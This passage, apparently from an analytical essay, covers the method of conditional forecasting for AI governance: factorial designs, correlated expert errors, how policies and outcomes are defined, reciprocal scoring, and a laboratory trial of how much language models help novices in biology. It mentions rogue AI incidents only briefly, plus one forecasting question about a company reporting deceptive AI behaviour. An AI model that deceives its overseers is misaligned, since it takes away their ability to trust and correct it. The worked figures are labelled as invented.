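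An estimate of the auditing laws' effects should include the earlier deadlines, because Newsom could not have brought them forward if the laws didn't exist. The White House accord is harder to classify. Six companies signed it on September 29, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), and on December 3 they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by January 31 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). We can't tell from the order of events whether they would have signed without California's laws. If they would have, none of the accord's benefits are effects of those laws. A forecast conditional on the laws would still include the benefits if a common cause made both the laws and the accord more likely. One possible cause is the alarm over rogue AI incidents, which Kuang (2026)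 describes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* as the background to Newsom's order. But if the companies signed partly to head off state regulation, some of the accord's benefits are effects of the state's laws.

The agreement with China was part of a wider package. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two sides planned to meet by November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks alongside a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs and an extended trade truce, all of which came from the two presidents' meetings in May and September. A forecast of the risk of conflict if the AI talks go ahead would therefore also include the benefits of calmer trade relations. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent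 said the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this commitment.

### Separating two policies

Researchers can separate the effects of two policies by asking forecasters for the risk under every combination of them, which statisticians call a factorial design. Two of the California panel's proposals, compulsory testing and the shutdown power, serve as an example. The invented figures below give the chance of a serious AI incident within two years if a decision imposed each combination.

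| | No shutdown power | Shutdown power |
|---|---|---|
| No compulsory testing | 10% | 9.5% |
| Compulsory testing | 9% | 6% |

Testing alone removes 1 point of risk and the shutdown power alone removes half a point, but together they remove 4. The extra 2.5 points are the interaction between the policies:

6 − 9 − 9.5 + 10 = −2.5.

An interaction like this is plausible because testers who find a dangerous model can't do much if nobody has the power to switch it off, and officials with that power need someone to tell them when to use it.

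Suppose legislators would probably adopt the two policies together, so that the shutdown power has an 80% chance if testing passes and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Even if the worlds with testing are no more dangerous to begin with, the conditional forecasts are

- with testing: 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 9% = 6.6%
- without testing: 0.05 × 9.5% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 10.0%.

The gap is 3.4 points, but a legislator who saw it and dropped the shutdown power to win votes for testing would get a reduction of 1 point. Aldred's workshop had the same problem with API restrictions and export controls.

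Policies can also overlap and together achieve less than the sum of their separate effects. The six companies in the White House accord have already promised to hire external auditors, so compulsory testing might add less at those companies than at a developer that never signed.

The number of combinations doubles with each added policy. Three policies need 8 forecasts, six need 64 and ten need 1,024. Asking for each forecast under two background states doubles these numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists compared each of six policies with a baseline in which governments adopted none of them. That takes only seven forecasts per outcome, but it can't show whether two policies strengthen or weaken each other. Adding a question for each of the 15 pairs would bring the total to 22, which is enough if the effects of larger combinations can be worked out from those of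 single policies and pairs.

Researchers could instead divide the combinations among respondents, but many respondents would then not give both of the forecasts needed to calculate a difference. McCaslin and colleagues faced a similar gap because the experts they interviewed answered different sets of questions. To diagram how certain events would change the experts' forecasts of extinction, they multiplied the whole group's average forecast, 17%, by the average factor by which each event raised or lowered the risk. The resulting percentages may not match any expert's beliefs.

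### When one government's rule changes another's risks

Interference produces a similar table, with governments in place of policies. Suppose the world has a 10% chance of a serious AI incident over two years, and developers in California account for 6 of those 10 points. A safety rule halves the risk from any development it covers. (These figures are also invented, and adding small risks together is only approximate.) If nobody moved, California's rule would reduce the total to 7%. But if a third of the state's AI development moved away, the rule would cover only 4 points of risk. It would cut those to 2 and leave the other 6 unchanged, for a total of 8%. If every government had the rule, developers would gain nothing by moving.

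| | No rule elsewhere | Same rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No rule in California | 10% | 8% |
| Rule in California | 8% | 5% |

The rule lowers the risk from 10% to 8% if only California or only the other governments adopt it, and to 5% if they all do. California's legislators need to know the expected effect of their own decision, which includes the chance that other governments copy them. Suppose the others have a 25% chance of adopting the rule if California does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The risk is then 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 5% = 7.25% with a California rule and 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 8% = 9.8% without one, so California's adoption lowers the risk by about 2.6 percentage points.

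Rivals' reactions could raise or lower this figure. A rule that slows the leading companies also slows rivals that depend on their published methods, but it may encourage other rivals to invest more in the hope of catching up. Whether developers relocate also depends on the type of rule. A developer can avoid a limit on training by training in another state, but moving doesn't help against a rule that covers every model on sale in California. The two auditing laws give developers little reason to leave, since they don't require audits, but a cap on using AI to design AI would give them a much stronger one.

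American export controls show how companies can avoid a rule by moving activity to places it doesn't cover. On November 16, the Commerce Department tightened the controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is headquartered in the United States. A forecaster who expected the earlier controls to cut Chinese companies off from these chips would have overestimated their effect. The new rule is evidence that officials thought the gap worth closing, but it doesn't show how much computing power Chinese companies obtained this way.

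Foreign policy experts seem to expect imitation between countries. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a 2026 survey with 362 responses. The most common view was that a US–China agreement would be the most likely trigger for a binding agreement among many countries. In the same survey, 43% thought a binding treaty would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents had nuclear arms control in mind. However, the survey asked what could change respondents' *estimates*, so the answers may reflect what they would infer from a treaty rather than what they think it would cause. They might expect countries to sign one only after two or three powers had pulled far ahead, so that a treaty would be evidence of concentration that had already happened.

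A survey can separate these effects by spelling out what other governments do:

1. California adopts the rule on March 1, and no other government adopts a similar one for two years.
2. Every government with a leading AI developer adopts the rule on March 1.
3. California adopts the rule on March 1, and other governments and companies respond as the forecaster expects.

Each question needs a matching version in which California has no rule or, for the second question, there is no rule anywhere. A treaty negotiator needs the answer to the second question, and a California legislator needs the answer to the third. The first question is useful for checking that the answers are consistent, although no legislature can guarantee the situation it describes. In the example, a respondent who answers 8% to the first question and 5% to the second, and gives a 25% chance of imitation, should answer 7.25%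 to the third. The question about imitation also has to treat California's rule as imposed, because an alarming incident could lead both California and Congress to act.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Adding experts to a panel makes its average more accurate only if their errors differ. Suppose each of n forecasters makes an error with an average of zero and a variance of σ², and the errors of two forecasters have an average correlation of r. The variance of the panel's average is the sum of the n individual variances and the n(n − 1) covariances between different forecasters, divided by n²:

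[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The average of m independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/m. The panel is therefore as accurate as m independent forecasters, where

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The biorisk survey had 46 experts. If r were 0.5, they would amount to 46 / 23.5 ≈ 2 independent forecasters. A thousand experts with the same correlation would also amount to about two, because m can never exceed 1/r. Ten people with a correlation of 0.2 would amount to about 3.6 independent forecasters, so recruiting a few people who think differently can be better than recruiting many who think alike.

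Nobody knows the true value of r for that panel. Measuring it would take many questions with known answers, and there have been far too few large man-made epidemics to provide them. But the experts do seem to share errors. On one question, most of the study's respondents erred in the same direction, expecting AI to take years longer than it did to match a team of virologists on a test.

A survey's design can make forecasters' answers more correlated. The Forecasting Research Institute showed respondents to its economic survey the average forecasts of an earlier panel before asking how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were. The economists gave moderate progress 47.4%, almost the same as the earlier panel's 47.9%. They didn't simply copy the panel, since they gave slow progress 38.6% compared with its 29.8%, but any mistake in the panel's figures could have influenced all of them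 at once.

People with similar backgrounds may also share errors. In Brandt and Segal's survey, 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected a few actors to control advanced AI in 2035, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over. The oldest group was the largest, with 95 people, while the 35 to 49 group had 65. Swapping the sizes of these two groups would raise the share of all respondents who expected this from 46% to about 50%, which would erase the survey's small majority for the opposite view.

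Asking the same people about more outcomes doesn't help much either. Economists who expected growth of at least 5% with rapid AI progress also expected labour force participation to be 46.6% in 2050 under that scenario, while the other economists expected 58.0%. If they are wrong about how such powerful AI would change the economy, both forecasts will be wrong.

Repeated forecasts from one language model are likely to be an extreme case, because every run shares the errors the model learned in training. If r is 0.9, 46 runs are equivalent to about 1.1 independent forecasts. Averaging them removes the random variation between runs but not the shared errors.

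For the same reason, close agreement among experts doesn't mean their estimate is precise. Suppose 46 experts estimate how much a policy lowers a risk, and their estimates have a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1 point. Treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 2 ± 0.3 points. But if the correlation r between their errors is 0.5, they also share an error with a standard deviation of 1 point, which doesn't show up in the spread of their estimates, and the interval is 2 ± 2 points. If they had all taken their estimate from one report, there would be no spread, however wrong the report was.

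Errors that raise both of a person's forecasts by the same amount cancel when one forecast is subtracted from the other, but a mistake that forecasters share about the policy's effect does not. As a result, r can be higher or lower for estimates of an effect than for forecasts of the risk itself.

### Each person's difference first

Subtracting one median from another can misjudge the size of an effect, as with the three imaginary biorisk experts, and it can also get the direction wrong. In this invented example, three experts forecast a disaster with and without a law, and each expert's answers are consistent:

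| | Chance of the law | Risk with the law | Risk without it | Overall risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 80% | 6% | 5% | 5.8% | +1 |
| Second expert | 50% | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | +1 |
| Third expert | 10% | 1% | 12% | 10.9% | −11 |
| Median | 50% | 2% | 5% | 5.8% | +1 |

The median risk is 2% with the law and 5% without it, so the law appears to lower the risk by 3 points, although two of the three experts forecast a higher risk with it. The median of the experts' individual differences is an increase of 1 point. The medians also break the rule that the overall risk must lie between the risk with the law and the risk without it, because the median overall risk is 5.8%, higher than both.

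Means are better in one respect, because the difference between two means always equals the mean of the individual differences, here −3 points. However, that figure comes entirely from the third expert, and the means of conditional forecasts can still be inconsistent with the mean overall risk. Averaging the joint probabilities (such as the chance of both the law and a disaster) and then dividing by the average chance of the law would make the conditional and overall forecasts consistent. But this gives the first expert eight times as much weight as the third in the forecast with the law, only because the first thinks the law is more likely to pass, which is no reason to trust that expert more about the law's effects. With opinions this divided, officials should see the individual differences as well as any average.

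McCaslin and colleagues also calculated each forecaster's value of information before averaging. They warn that a group's average change in forecast can give a "quite different" impression from the average of the individual values.

Individual forecasters aren't always consistent either. In the economic survey, a person's forecast with no scenario assumed has to lie between their lowest and highest forecasts for the three scenarios, and the researchers excluded answers that didn't. Among the 401 members of the public, they excluded 106 (26%) for growth in 2030 and 33% for labour force participation. They excluded only 7% of the 159 economists, AI specialists and superforecasters on each question, but they had first pointed out these groups' inconsistencies and let them revise their answers, so the difference doesn't measure skill alone.

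This was a lenient test. Someone who forecasts growth of 2%, 3% and 5% in the three scenarios and thinks them equally likely should expect 3.3% overall, but any answer from 2% to 5% would pass. The revisions and exclusions changed the medians only slightly. For example, the economists' median forecast for growth in 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. But changes of this size could matter when researchers estimate a policy's effect, because the median economist expected the "Manhattan Project for AI" to add only 0.3 percentage points to growth overall.

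It is easy to check a language model in the same way. Opus 5's forecasts for the pause imply an overall risk of 0.015 × 62% + 0.985 × 8% ≈ 8.8%. A researcher could ask it for the overall risk in several separate sessions, without showing it the earlier answers, and average the results. If the average were 15%, at least one of its forecasts would have to be wrong. An average near 8.8% would show that the forecasts are consistent with each other, but they could still be inaccurate.

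## Defining the policy and the outcome

Forecasts can be consistent with each other and still describe different policies. One forecaster's "pause on frontier training" may last six months and another's ten years. The best-known ideas for a pause differ at least that much. The House bill has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and no fixed end date, while the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for six months. Two other versions involve several countries:

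- In one of the workshop scenarios that Aldred describes, the United States leads the world towards a treaty against training runs above about 10²⁸ operations, a thousand times the House threshold. Governments can track chips centrally and shut them down remotely.
- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit dangerous research as well as the scale of training, and rely heavily on verification because the parties don't trust each other.

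AI pauses can differ in threshold, scope, enforcement and duration. Three options for each feature would give 81 possible pauses. The risk under "a pause" has no single value until someone specifies which pause they mean.

### An average over versions

Forecasters who get a vague question have to fill in the details themselves, and their answer becomes an average over the versions they expect. If v stands for a version,

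P(Y | do(pause)) = Σ P(Y | do(v)) × P(v),

where P(v) is the chance that a pause would take that form. Suppose the risk of a billion-dollar disaster is 9% without a pause, and two forecasters agree completely about what each version would do. (All these figures are invented.)

| Version of the pause | Risk if imposed | Chance of this version, first forecaster | Chance of this version, second forecaster |
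|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, three companies, no inspections | 9% | 60% | 10% |
| Two years, US runs above 10²⁶ operations, inspections | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| Indefinite, US runs above 10²⁵ operations, no inspections | 11% | 15% | 10% |
| Indefinite, US and China, verification | 3% | 5% | 30% |
| Average risk with "a pause" | | 8.4% | 5.9% |

The first forecaster expects a pause to lower the risk by 0.6 points and the second expects 3.1, only because they disagree about which version Congress would pass. Both estimates are averages over the possible versions, so neither helps a legislator who is considering the third one. That version raises the risk by 2 points, because training moves abroad to less careful developers.

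In an ordinary conditional forecast, the version of a policy that passes is also evidence about the world. Congress would probably pass the strictest pauses only after the worst shocks, so those pauses would tend to look the most dangerous.

One remedy is to ask about each version separately. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* did this for limits on sending trained models abroad. About a dozen forecasters gave an 89% chance to a rule that denied transfers to some entities, 10% to one that covered at least 100 countries, and 3% to a complete ban with secret licences or no new ones. On those figures, if the US restricts transfers at all, the chance that the restriction covers at least 100 countries is only about one in nine. A forecast conditional on "the US restricts transfers" would therefore mostly reflect narrow rules and be a poor guide to a broad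 one.

Surveys often don't specify which version of a policy respondents should consider. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that experts gave 18 of 24 risks from AI more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual, but only five of them if "pragmatic mitigations" are in place. One respondent could take that phrase to mean voluntary testing and another could take it to mean licensing, so a government couldn't tell from the result which measures to adopt.

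### Hernán's argument, and a reply

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, who co-wrote the textbook *Causal Inference*, has made this argument about obesity. People can lose weight by exercising, eating less, having surgery or smoking more, and these have very different effects on how long they live. "The effect of obesity on mortality" is therefore too vague to estimate until a researcher says how people's weight would change. Nobody could supply every detail, so Hernán asks only for a description precise enough that experts see no remaining ambiguity that would affect the outcome. For a pause, the name of the agency in charge is probably irrelevant, but it matters a great deal whether developers may keep improving models they have already trained.

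Other epidemiologists, including Jan Vandenbroucke, have replied that such a strict standard would exclude useful knowledge about causes. Smoking is a good example in their favor. The researchers who linked it to lung cancer in the 1950s made one of the most valuable findings in the history of medicine, even though cigarettes differ in strength, people inhale them differently, and the researchers didn't specify how anyone would quit.

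Vagueness mattered little there because practically every way of smoking cigarettes is harmful. A broad question about AI policy can also be informative if all the plausible versions of the policy change the risk in the same direction, but those in the table don't. Researchers can check this by asking each respondent for the best and worst plausible versions as well as the average. If even the worst version lowers the risk, the broad answer is useful. If the answers range from 3% to 11%, as they do here, a legislator needs to specify a version before the forecast is useful.

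### Outcomes that someone had to write down

The outcome needs to be defined as carefully as the policy. The AI Pathways workshop, the conditional trees study and a recent expert survey each turned a vague worry into written resolution criteria, but the criteria were quite different.

The workshop counted an event as a "moderate catastrophe" if a senior official of a permanent Security Council member made a public statement of concern. Aldred adds that a series of disasters within 30 days could also qualify. This rule is easy to apply, since anyone can look up whether a minister made a statement, but it measures how officials react rather than how much damage AI does. It could include a faked video that embarrasses a foreign minister and might exclude a slow fraud that costs pensioners billions. The rule is also a bad way to judge policy. The House bill would create a Department of Artificial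 Intelligence, whose head would presumably sit in the cabinet and regularly comment on AI accidents. Those comments could make "moderate catastrophes" more common under the bill even if accidents became rarer.

The conditional trees study used numbers instead. An expert had described a warning shot in which AI locks many people out of control over their lives in some important administrative domain, causing significant harm, and society responds inadequately. McCaslin and colleagues turned this into a question about "administrative disempowerment", which resolves positively if AI systems do any one of the following by 2030:

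- keep at least 1% of a country's population from all or a substantial part of their money for a year, or freeze domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens of a liberal democracy from voting in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months
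- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to some housing or jobs for a year.

The question also includes figures for comparison. For example, the US No Fly List had 81,000 people on it in 2016, and felons who have lost the right to vote make up about 2.5% of the American voting-age population. Two people applying these criteria to the same events would usually agree, although they could still disagree about whether an AI system was "responsible" when an official had approved its recommendation.

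The question is now precise, but it no longer includes the inadequate response. If an AI system wrongly struck 5% of voters from the rolls and the country reran the election a month later, the question would resolve positively even though the expert's fear had not come true. A law guaranteeing quick appeals and reruns could therefore prevent most of the harm the expert had in mind without changing the forecast.

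Precise criteria can still miss the event that people care about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the *initial public release* of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all foreign nationals. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company responded by switching off both models for every customer. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*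 (2026) calls the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

The institute ruled that the order did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. They came out that Tuesday (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*), so the same order four days earlier might well have counted.

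The institute's ruling seems right for both models. For Fable 5, it follows directly from the wording. Mythos 5 is less clear because the public never had access to it. Anthropic was offering it through a programme that NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) puts at about 200 organisations, so one could argue that its initial public release still lay ahead. But the order suspended access that some people already had, and no public release of Mythos 5 was waiting for approval. Some forecasters had expected restrictions to come late because governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its publication, and the June order fits their reasoning.

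The ruling would matter more if the restriction were the condition in a conditional pair. Suppose, to use invented figures, that restricting a dangerous model cuts some risk from 10% to 6%, whether the government acts before or after release. If the government restricts the model after release in half of the worlds that officially have "no restriction", the forecast for those worlds is 8%. The gap between the two forecasts is then 2 points instead of 4, because the comparison group includes restrictions that don't count.

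Thresholds joined by "or" also need checking, because one may be much easier to meet than the other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a single event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050. The dollar thresholds are the same, but the death thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000. The first definition is easier to meet through financial losses and the second through deaths, so a policy that prevents only expensive accidents could look very effective under the first and nearly useless under the second.

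### When a law changes the count

A policy can change how much harm people record as well as how much occurs. Suppose AI developers have 100 serious incidents a year and report 20% of them, so the official count is 20. A new law makes reporting compulsory, and developers become more careful because they know regulators will hear about their mistakes. Incidents fall to 70, and developers report 80% of those. The official count nearly triples to 56, even though incidents fell by 30%.

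This problem differs from selection because the law really does cause the rise in recorded incidents. If a regulator chose at random which developers had to report, those developers would still have the higher count. A forecaster asked whether there will be more than 40 recorded incidents should say almost certainly yes with the law and almost certainly no without it. Both forecasts would be correct, but nobody wants to minimise the number of recorded incidents.

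The recorded count is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that developers report. If 20 of 100 incidents were recorded before and only 70 now occur, the count rises whenever developers report more than 20/70 of them, or about 29%. A reporting law that works should raise the share above that level, so we should expect the count to go up. The count could also fall with no improvement in safety if heavy fines for incidents led developers to hide them.

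The answers to some existing forecasting questions depend on what gets reported as well as on what happens. One question in the conditional trees study, on deceptive AI, can resolve positively if a leading AI company publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. A law requiring companies to publish such findings would make that much more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion by 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Some of that gap could come from better reporting, for instance if AI assistants file complaints for victims who otherwise wouldn't.

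The best solution is to choose an outcome that people would notice with or without the policy, such as deaths or a hospital closing its emergency department. Severe events are hard to hide, so raising the severity threshold reduces the distortion, but it also makes the outcome rarer, so learning from it takes longer. For more common incidents, a regulator could inspect a random sample of developers in the same way before and after the law. If neither is possible, a survey can ask respondents to estimate the true number of incidents and the share reported, with and without the law. Those answers are harder to score, but they separate the law's effect on incidents from its effect on reporting.

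### Panels as judges

Some outcomes are too contested to measure by counting. McCaslin and colleagues appointed judges for several of these. Their question on whether extinction-level pathogens are feasible requires 60% of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists to agree that someone could probably create one within 70 years, and 30% to agree that it could cost less than $5 million. Another question, on whether AI has become capable of advanced planning, resolves when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is at least 90% confident that a system meeting his definition exists. Asking one person gives a clear answer, but forecasters then have to predict that person's standards, which may change.

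Panels have the same problem on a larger scale, and it can confuse the researchers too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. After readers criticized this, it revised the report to describe the figure as an expected share of panelists, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

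The two quantities can differ considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%, which is 1.5 times the forecaster's own probability.

A policy can also influence the judges. Experts who campaigned for or against a law may see the results that support their position more readily than those that don't. Organisers can limit this bias by choosing the judges and writing their instructions before the policy decision, and by asking them about events ("did the attackers use an AI model?") instead of whether the policy succeeded.

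### Forecasters who predict each other

A panel that won't meet until 2100 can't motivate anyone today. Metaculus hosts four conditional pairs from the conditional trees study, each about human extinction from AI by 2100. The series McCaslin and colleagues opened there in August 2024 ends on July 1, 2100.

Reciprocal scoring, in which teams of strong forecasters predict each other's medians, gives them a reason to work hard now. In the version Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) used for policy in *Reciprocal Scoring*, the two teams can't communicate, and each forecaster's earnings fall as the squared distance between their answer and the other team's median grows. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might work because, if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

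Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who deviates alone loses the prize. Suppose Anna always does the serious modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does. If all three also expect serious modelling to lead everyone to the same number, the only stable outcome is for everyone to do it.

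That last condition is hard to meet for AI risk. The concerned and sceptical groups that Karger described to 80,000 Hours were at 25% and 0.1% after a lot of serious work. If organisers randomly split those people into two large teams, the teams' medians would probably be similar, but only because each team contained the same disagreement.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using private information. Someone who has read an obscure foreign article scores better by ignoring it if the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a team of any size could miss an AI developer's unpublished test results.

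The evidence comes from two studies in one preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities that would be known within a month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and told a third that nobody would score its forecasts. The median standardised error (lower is better) was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the unscored group. The accuracy group did somewhat better than the matching group on a second measure, which covered participants' full range of estimates (p = 0.03). So rewarding people for predicting good forecasters is nearly as effective as rewarding them for accuracy, at least for short-term questions where the current value is easy to look up, such as next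 month's oil price.

The second study is closer to AI governance. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters each estimated how many Americans would die of Covid if the government immediately imposed each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths prevented in 2020. They expected a bundle of mask measures and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000.

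The same forecasters' median for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. These errors are in the forecasts for no new policy, so the ranking could still be right. But forecasters who underestimated the epidemic that badly may also have misjudged how many deaths a policy could prevent, and readers could not have detected this from the agreement between the teams.

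Later research doesn't settle whether the forecasters were right to rank the stay-at-home order first among single policies. Several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked, but Karger and colleagues point out that the order the forecasters considered was stricter than most American ones, because it let non-essential workers leave home only for doctors, hospitals and groceries. That difference may explain the disagreement, or the forecasters may have been wrong, and studies of looser orders can't show which.

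Two teams can agree on a number that nobody believes. Suppose every forecaster privately thinks that a pause would lower a risk by 5 points but assumes that the others think 2. Each does best by answering 2, so the teams' medians match. This probably wasn't a large problem in the Covid study, where 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they always gave their true beliefs, and the other seven reported small departures. The problem could be worse for a politically charged subject such as a pause, where people have firm ideas about what experts are supposed to think.

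Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that reciprocal scoring provides "only intersubjective truth". They call it a silver standard and propose pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get some feedback before the long-range question resolves. That seems the right use for it. A large disagreement between the teams is a useful warning, but agreement adds little if both teams have read the same reports.

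### A model pair

The June directive is a good rule to practise on because a single department issued it on a known date with known terms. The pair of questions below applies those terms to an invented future decision. In the example, the organisers ask both questions on March 1, 2027, the day before the Secretary of Commerce decides.

1. *Setting for both forecasts.* An American developer released a model to the public on February 26, 2027. Commerce officials have found a way around the safeguards that stop people from using it to look for software flaws. Nobody has reported an attack that used the model.
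2. *With the directive.* On March 2, the Secretary orders the developer to suspend all access to the model by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the developer's own employees. The order takes effect at once, stays in force until August 31, 2027, and carries fines for violations.
3. *Without the directive.* No federal agency orders any restriction on access to the model before September 1, 2027.
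4. *What to assume.* Treat the Secretary's choice as if a coin toss had settled it, so that it reveals nothing about the model or about attackers. Let everything afterwards respond as you expect. The developer may switch the model off for everyone, attackers may turn to other models, and other governments may act.
5. *Outcome.* Between March 3 and August 31, 2027, a cyberattack forces at least one American hospital to turn ambulances away for 24 hours or more, and the attackers used an AI model, of any make, to find or exploit a software flaw.
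6. *Resolution.* The organisers list all such closures from ambulance services' records. Five investigators of cyberattacks, whom the organisers named before March 2, decide by majority vote whether the attackers more likely than not used AI in this way. They publish their decision by February 28, 2028.
7. *Answers.* Give the probability of the outcome with the directive and without it, and then the chance that the Secretary will in fact issue the directive.

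The outcome covers every AI model because attackers might switch from one to another. If it covered only the suspended model, the directive would look like a success even if just as many hospitals closed to ambulances. Ambulance services should record these closures in the same way whatever the Secretary decides. The directive is more likely to affect the investigators' judgement, because a developer that has switched its model off may keep fewer records of how people used it.

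At most one of the two forecasts will be scored, so the organisers can add a reciprocal question about the difference between them to give forecasters a reason to think about both. The answers would apply to an order issued after a public release. An order that blocked the release would be a different version of the policy and would need its own pair of forecasts.

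## How well forecasters predict effects that can be checked

Organisers can score at most one of the two forecasts in a pair about a government order, so they can't score the forecast of the order's effect. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment and who doesn't. The difference between the two groups' results estimates the treatment's effect, so we can check a forecast of the effect if someone predicted both results beforehand.

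### A laboratory trial and its forecasts

The trial closest to AI policy tested whether language models help novices with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran it in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory with almost no instructions. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, to assemble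 pieces of DNA into plasmids (small rings of DNA), and to produce a harmless virus. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the language models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues later combined the evidence from all the tasks in one statistical model. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports the resulting ratio as 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.4. This analysis is more informative, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had completed all three core tasks.

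Parry and colleagues collected the forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The last two columns below are calculated from the other figures.

| | Internet only | With language models | Difference, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.25 |
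| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.00 |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.33 |

The forecasters overestimated the novices and greatly overestimated the models. An answer of 12% for both groups would have been much closer to the measured effect than the median forecaster's answer.

Parry and colleagues note that superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst. That is true of the two success rates, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. It is less clear which group best predicted the effect. The ratio between the virologists' two medians is closer to the trial's result than the superforecasters' ratio, and almost equal to the later estimate of 1.32. In percentage points, the superforecasters are slightly closer. Both comparisons use group medians, which can misstate the effect a typical forecaster expected. Predicting how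 many people will succeed is a different skill from predicting how much a treatment changes that number, and the trial is too small to show which group is better at predicting the change.

Whether the trial refutes the forecasts also depends on the measure. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 points, which excludes the 15-point gain that the median forecaster expected. But it doesn't exclude a doubling of the success rate, because doubling 6.6% adds only 6.6 points. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success by the models.

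### Which step the designers misjudged

Hong and colleagues had to forecast the results themselves to decide how many people to recruit. They assumed even larger gains than the forecasters predicted, with a separate assumption for each task. Each pair of figures below gives the success rate with the internet only, then with language models.

| Task | Designers' assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
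| Cell culture | 53%, 58% | 55%, 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5%, 85.5% | 18%, 16% |
| Virus production | 42%, 63% | 12%, 18% |
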